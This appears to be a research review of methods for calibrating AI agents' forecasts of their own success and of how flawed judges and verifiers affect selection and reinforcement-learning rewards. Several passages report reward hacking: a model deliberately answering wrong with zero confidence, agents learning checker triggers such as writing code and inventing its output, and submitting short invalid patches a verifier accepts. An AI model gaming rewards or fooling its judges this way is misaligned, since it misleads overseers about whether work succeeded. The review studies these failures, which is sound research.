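If a model is rewarded only for its Brier score and also produces the answer being judged, it can earn the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Yang and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B this way. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) on three sets of text questions fell from 0.276 to 0.081, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.9% to 23.3%.

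Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by paying for correctness too:

$$r = Y - (c - Y)^2$$

When *c* equals *p*, the expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being right. The proof requires a scoring rule with bounded penalties, which rules out the logarithmic score. Under that score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given 0% confidence.

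The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information to answer with confidence. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | ECE |
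|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separately trained judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. But some of the discrimination was present without that reward. When the model was rewarded only for correctness, the token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, higher than any in the table, although their ECE was 0.36.

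### An agent that forecasts its own result

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) applied the Brier reward to whole agent episodes, which may take dozens of steps before the result is known, rather than to single answers. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). At every step it wrote an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole episode would succeed. A missing or unreadable number counted as 50.

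In the first experiments, which were offline, the model read the beginning of a recorded episode and wrote the next action and a forecast. Its actions never affected the episode. Its reward was 0.5 for repeating the recorded action, 0.2 for a readable number, and up to 0.3 for the accuracy of the forecast. The table gives the AUROC of several signals on recordings that Hathidara held out of training.

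| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| The same, only where the agent gave a readable number | 0.61 | 0.62 | too few |
| Token entropy, untrained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and length of output | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of step and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

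The improvement from about 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 overstates how much the agent learned about predicting success. The untrained agent often gave no readable number, and on WebShop it gave one in only 8% of samples. When it did, its forecasts were already somewhat informative. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are over possible next tokens, requires no training and beat the trained forecasts in ALFWorld. A formula using only how far the episode had gone and how much the agent had written also beat them there. After Hathidara removed the effects of step and length, the trained forecasts still had some skill in all three environments, while the untrained forecasts had almost none. The WebShop figures are based on about 20 successful steps.

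Six versions of the accuracy reward gave similar AUROCs on WebShop, from 0.82 to 0.88. One of them, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, is not a proper score. AUROC can't show whether that matters, because it ignores the scale of the forecasts, which a proper score is meant to get right. The training algorithm made a larger difference. With the same reward, one algorithm reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while another reached only 0.61 and 0.68.

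### Training on live episodes

In the online experiments, the ALFWorld agent learned from its own attempts. It tried each task six times. Training reinforced steps from successful attempts and steps with accurate forecasts, both measured against the average for that task. Hathidara tested four versions of the calibration reward against a format-only control, which rewarded success and readable numbers but not accurate forecasts.

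| | Untrained | Format-only | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Mean forecast, all steps | 48% | 47% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |

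The control shows that extra training and tidier output were not responsible, because its calibration did not improve at all.

Hathidara warns that much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score comes from the agent learning the base rate. Failed episodes last longer, so only about 5% of all steps belong to successful episodes. A constant forecast of that rate would have a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. Among the first three steps of each episode, about 20% belong to successes, and a constant forecast would score between 0.151 and 0.162. Most of the trained agents did a little better, so they had learned something beyond the base rate.

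None of the four rewards was the pure Brier reward. To keep the forecasts away from 0% and 100%, two of them included a bonus of 0.4*c*(1 − *c*). Without any other adjustment, the forecast that maximises the expected reward is then

$$c = \frac{2p + 0.4}{2.8}$$

and an agent certain of failure should say 14%. This probably explains why both rewards with the bonus ended with an ECE of about 0.11, while the two that instead rewarded distance from the group's average forecast ended at about 0.05. It would have been useful to see the unmodified rule, which has no such distortion.

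### Hard tasks, late steps and bad attempts

An agent can rank successful steps above failed ones without knowing how the current attempt is going. Suppose it succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six at a hard task. It always forecasts an 80% chance of success on the easy task and 20% on the hard one. Of the 36 pairs of a success and a failure, 25 are in the right order, 10 are ties and 1 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.83. But within each task, the forecasts are all equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

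A step's position in the episode can have a similar effect. In ALFWorld, simply rating later steps lower gives an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps for the untrained agent, because late steps mostly come from long, failing episodes. The trained agents' forecasts scored 0.74 to 0.80 on the same measure.

Hathidara separates these effects by restricting which steps are compared. Using only the first three steps removes nearly all the advantage of position. Averaging the forecasts for each task leaves only the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them at the same step also removes the effect of position.

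| AUROC in ALFWorld | Untrained | Format-only | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, first step only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step, all steps | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training improves the forecasts most clearly at the first step. In one check, the untrained agent, set to always choose its most probable output, forecast exactly a 50% chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. It began to distinguish them only after the environment had responded. The trained agents could already tell many of the harder tasks from the easier ones at the first step. The training method makes this likely, because when all six attempts at a task fail, none stands out as better, and the agent mainly learns to give lower forecasts for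 similar tasks.

Even after training, it was hard to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen this comparison in advance as the main test, and training did not pass it with any of the four rewards. On tasks that had both successful and failed attempts before and after training, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09, but there were only 7 to 13 such tasks, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Training also didn't help with choosing which tasks to attempt. The half of the tasks with the highest early forecasts had a success rate of 36% before training and 35–36% after it.

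An agent that Hathidara trained separately in TextWorld improved at comparing attempts, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three. But the format-only control did about as well over those three steps when it gave readable numbers as often as the trained agent, so the gain may not come from the calibration reward. A larger, 14-billion-parameter ALFWorld agent improved by 0.03 over all tasks, which could be chance.

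### Using the record of the whole run

Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination because it starts from a single number. A statistical model that combines many numbers can improve it without retraining the agent. Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, computes 48 features from the token probabilities of a complete run. The features describe how the agent's certainty changed from step to step, how much it fluctuated within steps, what it was at the beginning and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression then converts the features into a probability of success. One version uses all 48 features, and another drops those that contribute little.

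Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, mostly sets of questions that an agent answers using tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers as correct or incorrect, and its grades matched those of human experts in 90–95% of the cases the experts checked. The table compares the reduced version with two simpler signals.

| | SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (graduate science) | Humanity's Last Exam |
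|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Token probability in the last step | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 48-feature method, reduced | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| **ECE** | | | |
| Stated confidence | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 48-feature method, reduced | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Discrimination improved moderately. The very low ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks, because the method's Brier score there was 0.090. A constant forecast of 10% would score the same if the agent succeeded about 10% of the time, as the other figures imply.

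The most useful features on GPQA were mostly the agent's certainty in its first and last steps, while those on SimpleQA were spread across several families. When trained on only 100 to 400 runs, the small model had lower errors than neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input, and its errors varied much less. It does need token probabilities, which some providers don't release.

### Report cards

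A model could also read a summary of its own record. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models report cards. Each card listed the grade the model had most often received on each of five benchmarks, which covered medicine, factual questions, competition mathematics, scientific programming and university-level examinations. Before answering a new question, the model predicted whether a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, would grade its answer "great", "ok" or "bad".

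Without a card, small models predicted their grades about as well as guessing, or worse. Averaged across the benchmarks, the cards improved accuracy by up to 55%. Training small models on their past grades, without a card, improved accuracy by 52% for Llama 3.2 1B and by 24% and 7% for two larger Llama models. It slightly reduced accuracy for the smallest model tested. On the programming benchmark, neither the cards nor the training reliably improved accuracy.

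These gains come mostly from knowing the base rate. A 1B model that fails nearly every competition problem can predict its grade almost perfectly by answering "bad" whenever it recognises a competition problem. Ashley and colleagues note that predictions were best for small models, whose grades varied least. The card contains no information about which questions within a benchmark the model will get right, and the new questions came from the same benchmarks as the card. The study measured agreement with a judge's grade rather than with a later outcome, and it collected no probabilities.

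### Scoring a whole series of forecasts

An agent that states its confidence at every step produces a series of forecasts, and a series that is badly wrong can still score well on the usual measures. The Tau2-Bench runs showed that AUROC is nearly the same for a well-scaled series and a severely overconfident one. In *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey argue that this failure matters whenever someone uses the numbers themselves, for example to hand a task to a person when the chance of success falls below 30%.

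The Brier score can also reward exaggeration if researchers first reduce the series of forecasts to one number, such as its average. Suppose the chance of success is 50% at the first step, and at the second it either rises to 80% or falls to 20%. If it rises, forecasts that match these chances average 65%, and the expected penalty is (0.65 − 0.80)² + 0.16 = 0.1825. If the agent instead forecasts 100% at the second step, the average is 75% and the expected penalty drops to 0.1625. Scoring only the last forecast avoids this problem, but then the agent can forecast anything at the first step without affecting its score.

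The remedy that Raghu and colleagues propose is the Trajectory Proper Score, which scores every forecast against the final outcome before adding up:

$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, S(F_t, Y)$$

*F_t* is the forecast at step *t*, *S* is a strictly proper score such as the Brier or logarithmic score, and the weights *w_t* are positive and fixed in advance. The expected score is best only when every forecast equals the true probability at that step. In the example, forecasting 100% instead of 80% at the second step would raise that step's expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.20 and leave the first step's unchanged. The default weights are larger for early steps, where a warning is most useful. In a three-step run, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

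Runs that reach a step limit have no recorded outcome, and leaving them out can distort the result. In a WebShop test, 145 of 308 usable runs reached the limit. They were three times as long as the completed runs, and their tasks were probably harder, yet the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. If researchers can restart the agent from where it stopped, they can estimate its chance of success and use that estimate to weight the scores for success and failure. Otherwise, Raghu and colleagues count the run as a failure. This changes the question from whether the agent would eventually succeed to whether it succeeds within the limit, which is often what a user wants to know.

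### Which gains carry over to new work?

Zhang and colleagues fitted their method on one benchmark and used it unchanged on others, which gives the most direct evidence on transfer.

| Fitted on | Used on | ECE, fitted there | ECE, transferred | AUROC, fitted there | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
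| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

In the last row, discrimination transferred completely, but calibration became much worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice. A lower base rate is a simpler explanation, because it would make the forecasts too high without changing their order, as in the invented example.

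A version fitted on seven benchmarks was better calibrated on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, than a version fitted on GAIA itself (ECE of 0.118 against 0.142). But it was worse at separating successes from failures (AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69), and its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than that of a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25.

After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, the model's discrimination transferred to other questions better than its calibration did. On the six other sets of questions, the AUROC stayed at 0.68, but the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA. When Yang and colleagues used the same reward on another Qwen model, discrimination transferred less well. The AUROC was 0.75 on questions like those in training, 0.66 on one set of exam questions and 0.61 on another, where the untrained model scored 0.59. Asking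 the untrained model each question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed gave a higher average AUROC than training did (0.74 against 0.67), but took ten times as much computation per question.

Calibration is therefore easy to improve by a large amount, but the improvement lasts only as long as the base rate stays roughly the same or someone keeps measuring it. Discrimination improves less. Studies have shown gains for single answers, for complete runs by question-answering agents and, in ALFWorld, mainly for telling hard tasks from easy ones. Some of these gains carry over between similar sets of questions. None of the studies showed that a correction fitted to one agent worked for another, or tested forecasts of whether patches would pass hidden tests. Such gains may not carry over, since the critic trained on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on real OpenHands conversations.

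## What do forecasting errors do when forecasts select or reward work?

Whether a badly calibrated judge does harm depends on how people use its forecasts. They can run an agent several times on the same task and keep the attempt with the highest forecast. They can accept any work whose forecast exceeds a threshold, such as 80%, and send the rest to a person. They can use the forecasts as rewards when they train an agent with reinforcement learning. A judge whose forecasts are all 30 points too high can make the threshold useless without harming the selection or the rewards.

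### Errors that raise every forecast equally

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at one task, and the judge's forecasts are all 0.20 too high.

| | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C | Attempt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Judge's forecast | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Difference from the average, in both cases | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Passes a threshold of 0.5, correct forecast | no | no | yes | no |
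| Passes a threshold of 0.5, judge's forecast | yes | yes | yes | no |

Attempt C has the highest forecast either way, so the selection doesn't change, but two more attempts pass the threshold.

The rewards survive because training methods for language models often compare attempts at the same task with one another. In a widely used method called GRPO, attempt *i* with reward *r_i* counts in training as

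$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Subtracting the mean reward removes any constant error, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive multiplier. Cai, Wang and colleagues warn in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) that correcting the rewards by a constant and a positive multiplier beforehand can therefore have no effect. Consistent with this, an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) showed that changing the constant and the multiplier in the reward made almost no difference to the trained models. Those rewards came from running code, however, not from forecasts.

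A judge that is 10 points too high on every attempt at one task and 40 points too high on every attempt at another still ranks the attempts at each task correctly. A threshold is less reliable in this case because it applies the same cutoff to every task.

People often derive a threshold from costs. If a good patch is worth *B* and a bad one costs *C*, accepting a patch pays off on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

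If accepting a bad patch does four times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, the threshold for acceptance is a forecast of 0.8. The invented judge's forecasts of 0.9 would pass, but only 35% of those patches succeed, so accepting them would lose an average of 2.25 times the value of a good patch on each one. Recalibration would lower these forecasts below the threshold.

Some forecasting errors change the rewards without changing how attempts rank. Suppose three attempts have real chances of success of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and an overconfident judge gives them 0.70, 0.95 and 0.98. The best attempt still ranks first, but the middle one, which should score average, now scores well above the judge's average of about 0.88, so training reinforces it. If a judge gives every attempt nearly 100%, as Gemini 3 Pro did before the work began, training has hardly any differences to learn from.

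### Failures rated above successes

Adding or subtracting a constant cannot repair a ranking that puts failures above successes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how often the attempt with the highest forecast succeeds. Sort the possible forecasts into groups from lowest to highest. Let *o_b* be the success rate in group *b*, and *R_b* the share of attempts in that group or a lower one. With *N* independent attempts and random choice between ties,

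$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right) o_b$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the highest forecast falls in group *b*. The invented judge gave a forecast of 0.4 to 40% of patches, and 22.5% of those passed. It gave 0.9 to the other 60%, and 35% of those passed. The formula would give these results if all tasks were equally hard.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds | The judge's choice succeeds |
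|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 33% |
| 8 | 94% | 35% |

The chosen work can never succeed more often than work in the top group does, however many attempts the agent makes. Other ways of choosing are also limited. With enough attempts, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

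Selection only requires the judge to rank attempts at the same task, so being able to tell easy tasks from hard ones doesn't help. On SWE-bench Verified runs, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

### Accepting the first attempt that passes

A threshold becomes riskier when an agent can keep trying until an attempt passes, as in the early-stopping test of the OpenHands critic. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, and the agent cannot do the task. The judge has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of rejecting eight independent attempts in a row, so it accepts at least one failed attempt 57% of the time.

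An agent that sometimes succeeds has the same problem. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both successful and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar's formula for ending up with correct work within *N* attempts is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

If the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and the judge accepts 80% of successes and 10% of failures, *a* is 0.08 and *s* is 0.17. After eight attempts, the judge has a 36% chance of having accepted correct work, a 41% chance of having accepted wrong work and a 23% chance of having accepted nothing. More attempts can raise the chance of having accepted correct work to at most 0.08/0.17, or 47%.

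Real judges can be much more lenient than this. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the forecasts for failing patches were 70% or higher. At that rate, an agent that always fails would have an 86% chance of passing a 70% threshold at least once in two independent attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming problems. They used each problem's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine whether programs were actually correct. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts cost nothing. For weak models with a high penalty, it was zero. Hard problems take more attempts before a program passes, and that program is more often wrong.

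The 57% assumes that the judge's errors on the eight attempts are unrelated. If the agent made the same mistake every time and the judge always reacted to it the same way, the figure would stay at 10%. Asking more judges about each attempt doesn't reliably help, because judges share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. On those problems, a majority vote increased the ratio of wrong acceptances to right ones, so accepted answers became less reliable. This did not happen on a set of graduate-level science questions.

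### Rewards from a judge that makes mistakes

If a judge's verdict is the reward, its error rates determine how much an agent can learn. Let *t* be the share of successes that the judge accepts, *f* the share of failures that it accepts, and *Y* the true outcome. If errors are otherwise random, the average reward is

$$E[r \mid Y] = f + (t - f)\,Y$$

Comparing attempts with their average removes the first *f*. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, what remains is the true signal multiplied by *t* − *f*. For verdicts, this factor equals 2 × AUROC − 1. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures has an AUROC of 0.75 and passes on half the signal. At an AUROC of 0.5 the agent has nothing to learn from, and below 0.5 it learns to fail. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor somewhat, but not its sign.)

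Agents can often learn despite many random errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. The model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

### SWE-RM: one verifier for selection and rewards

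Shum and colleagues built their verifier, SWE-RM, to select and reward coding agents' work. It reads the whole record of a run and the final patch, then outputs YES or NO for whether the agent resolved the request. The probabilities of the two answers determine its score.

The verifier is a version of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. To train it, the team collected more than 400,000 runs by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000 were usable. They labelled the runs by their test results and left out tasks that no run had solved, since the tests for those tasks might be faulty.

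For the evaluation, each agent made 32 runs on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The AUROC and ECE cover all 16,000 runs. The selection result is the share of tasks solved when the verifier picks one of the 32 runs.

| Verifier | Flash: AUROC | Flash: ECE | Flash: solved | Max: AUROC | Max: ECE | Max: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one run per task | – | – | 51.6% | – | – | 67.0% |
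| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

Flash and Max are the two Qwen3-Coder models, and the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE verifiers come from earlier projects. SWE-RM's AUROCs are well above those of the prompted models that judged patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study, but the tasks were different and SWE-RM was trained on thousands of known results.

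On Flash's runs, the SWE-Gym verifier's AUROC was almost as high as SWE-RM's, but choosing runs with it worked no better than taking a single run. If its scores only need an order-preserving correction, poor calibration cannot be the reason, because the correction would leave every choice unchanged. The verifier may have been better at distinguishing between tasks than between runs of the same task. Run length also matters. When Shum and colleagues limited a verifier to 32,000 tokens, the SWE-Gym verifier's limit, it could score only 12.5% of runs because the others were too long.

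### Did poor calibration make training collapse?

Earlier in the project, Shum and colleagues compared two smaller verifiers, A and B. Selecting runs with A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points, and selecting with B raised it by 4.5. But when they used the verifiers' scores as rewards, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while the one trained with B became unstable and collapsed. They conclude that good selection results do not guarantee good rewards, and that a verifier used for training also needs good discrimination and calibration.

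The comparison supports the warning about selection results, but it cannot show that calibration matters, because B was also worse at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. B's ECE was about three times A's, and its AUROC was 0.095 lower. B often gave low scores to successful runs and high scores to failed ones, which would mislead an agent even if B's average forecast matched the actual success rate.

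The two verifiers were also trained on different data, though both used 20,000 runs. A's runs came from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure. B's came from a single collection, with four failures for every success, and included none by the agent under test.

The main training experiment has the same weakness. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the team compared four rewards, one of which combined the test result with SWE-RM's score *s*. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1 + *s*, one that failed them earned *s*, and one that the agent never finished earned *s* − 0.5. Since *s* lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt could never earn more than a successful one, whatever the verifier's scores. The agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% when trained with test results alone. The difference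 is 15 tasks out of 500, so chance may account for part of it, but the combined reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
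| "Poorly calibrated" verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The verifier in the last row did much worse, but it was trained on only 5,000 runs, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and had a lower AUROC and weaker calibration. Any of these differences could have caused the poor result.

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect harm from miscalibration. If the score *r* is itself the reward, the average training update is wrong by

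$$E\big[\,(r - P(\text{success} \mid r))\;\nabla \log \pi\,\big]$$

Here ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model to make that attempt more likely. These directions average to zero because making some attempts more likely makes others less likely. If the judge is too optimistic by the same amount at every score, the bracket is constant and the expression is zero, however large the ECE. The argument therefore applies only to miscalibration that varies with the score. Shum and colleagues trained their agents on rewards measured against the group average, which removes a constant error from each update, not just from the average update.

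In another experiment, they kept the amount of training data fixed and varied its ratio of successful to failed runs. This changed calibration a great deal but hardly affected discrimination.

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUROC, Flash | AUROC, Max | Solved, Flash | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
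| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

On Flash's runs, the ECE rose from 0.080 to 0.349, but the AUROC fell by only 0.027 and the selection result by less than two points. The verifiers had probably learned the wrong base rate. At a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training runs were successes, while Max solved 67% of its tasks. A verifier whose forecasts averaged 11% would be 56 points too low, close to the measured ECE of 0.541. The result at 1:4 fits this explanation less well. If the explanation is right, knowing the agent's real success rate would be enough to correct most of the calibration error.

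The table also suggests that B's low AUROC isn't due to its different ratio of successes to failures, since changing only the ratio never moved the AUROC by more than 0.027.

Training one agent with the 2:1 verifier and another with the 1:8 verifier would be a much better test of whether calibration matters for training, because the two verifiers have nearly the same discrimination. An even cleaner test would change only calibration, by applying different order-preserving distortions to a single verifier's scores. Shum and colleagues report no such training runs, and a search for later work found no experiment that varied only the calibration of success forecasts.

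### Errors that grow as the agent learns

An agent trained on a judge's rewards also learns which mistakes the judge rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with small language models solving sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker, introduced one kind of error at a time and tracked the checker's error rates throughout training.

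Random errors by the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting near misses did more harm, because by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all attempts earned the same reward and the model stopped improving.

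The team also made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

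The overall error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained from it.

Judges of agents' work make errors that an agent could learn to trigger. For example, Moon and colleagues' judges accepted more wrong Python programs when the code was labeled correct in a comment. This effect may be too small for an agent to exploit, since Gupta and Joshi report that a model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

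In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent's only final reward came from a verifier, a model that read the agent's patch, the tests and a reference solution, then predicted the test results. The agent improved steadily when the verifier reasoned before giving its verdict. When the verifier didn't reason first, the agent's runs became drastically shorter after step 20, because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the verifier accepted. In a separate comparison, reasoning raised the verifier's accuracy from 58% to 71%. These verifiers had an easier task than a forecaster because they saw the tests, and the paper doesn't report their calibration.

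*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends using test results as the main reward for fixing issues and learned judges only as a supplement, as in SWE-RM's combined reward. Checking only some attempts properly may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' setting, switching to a perfect checker every ten steps turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

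The closest record of a language-model judge becoming more lenient during training comes from medical questions, where a judge checked answers against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. The search found no study that recorded a judge's stated probabilities throughout an agent's training and compared them with test results. Without one, nobody can say how quickly a judge that was calibrated at the start becomes overconfident about the agent it is training.
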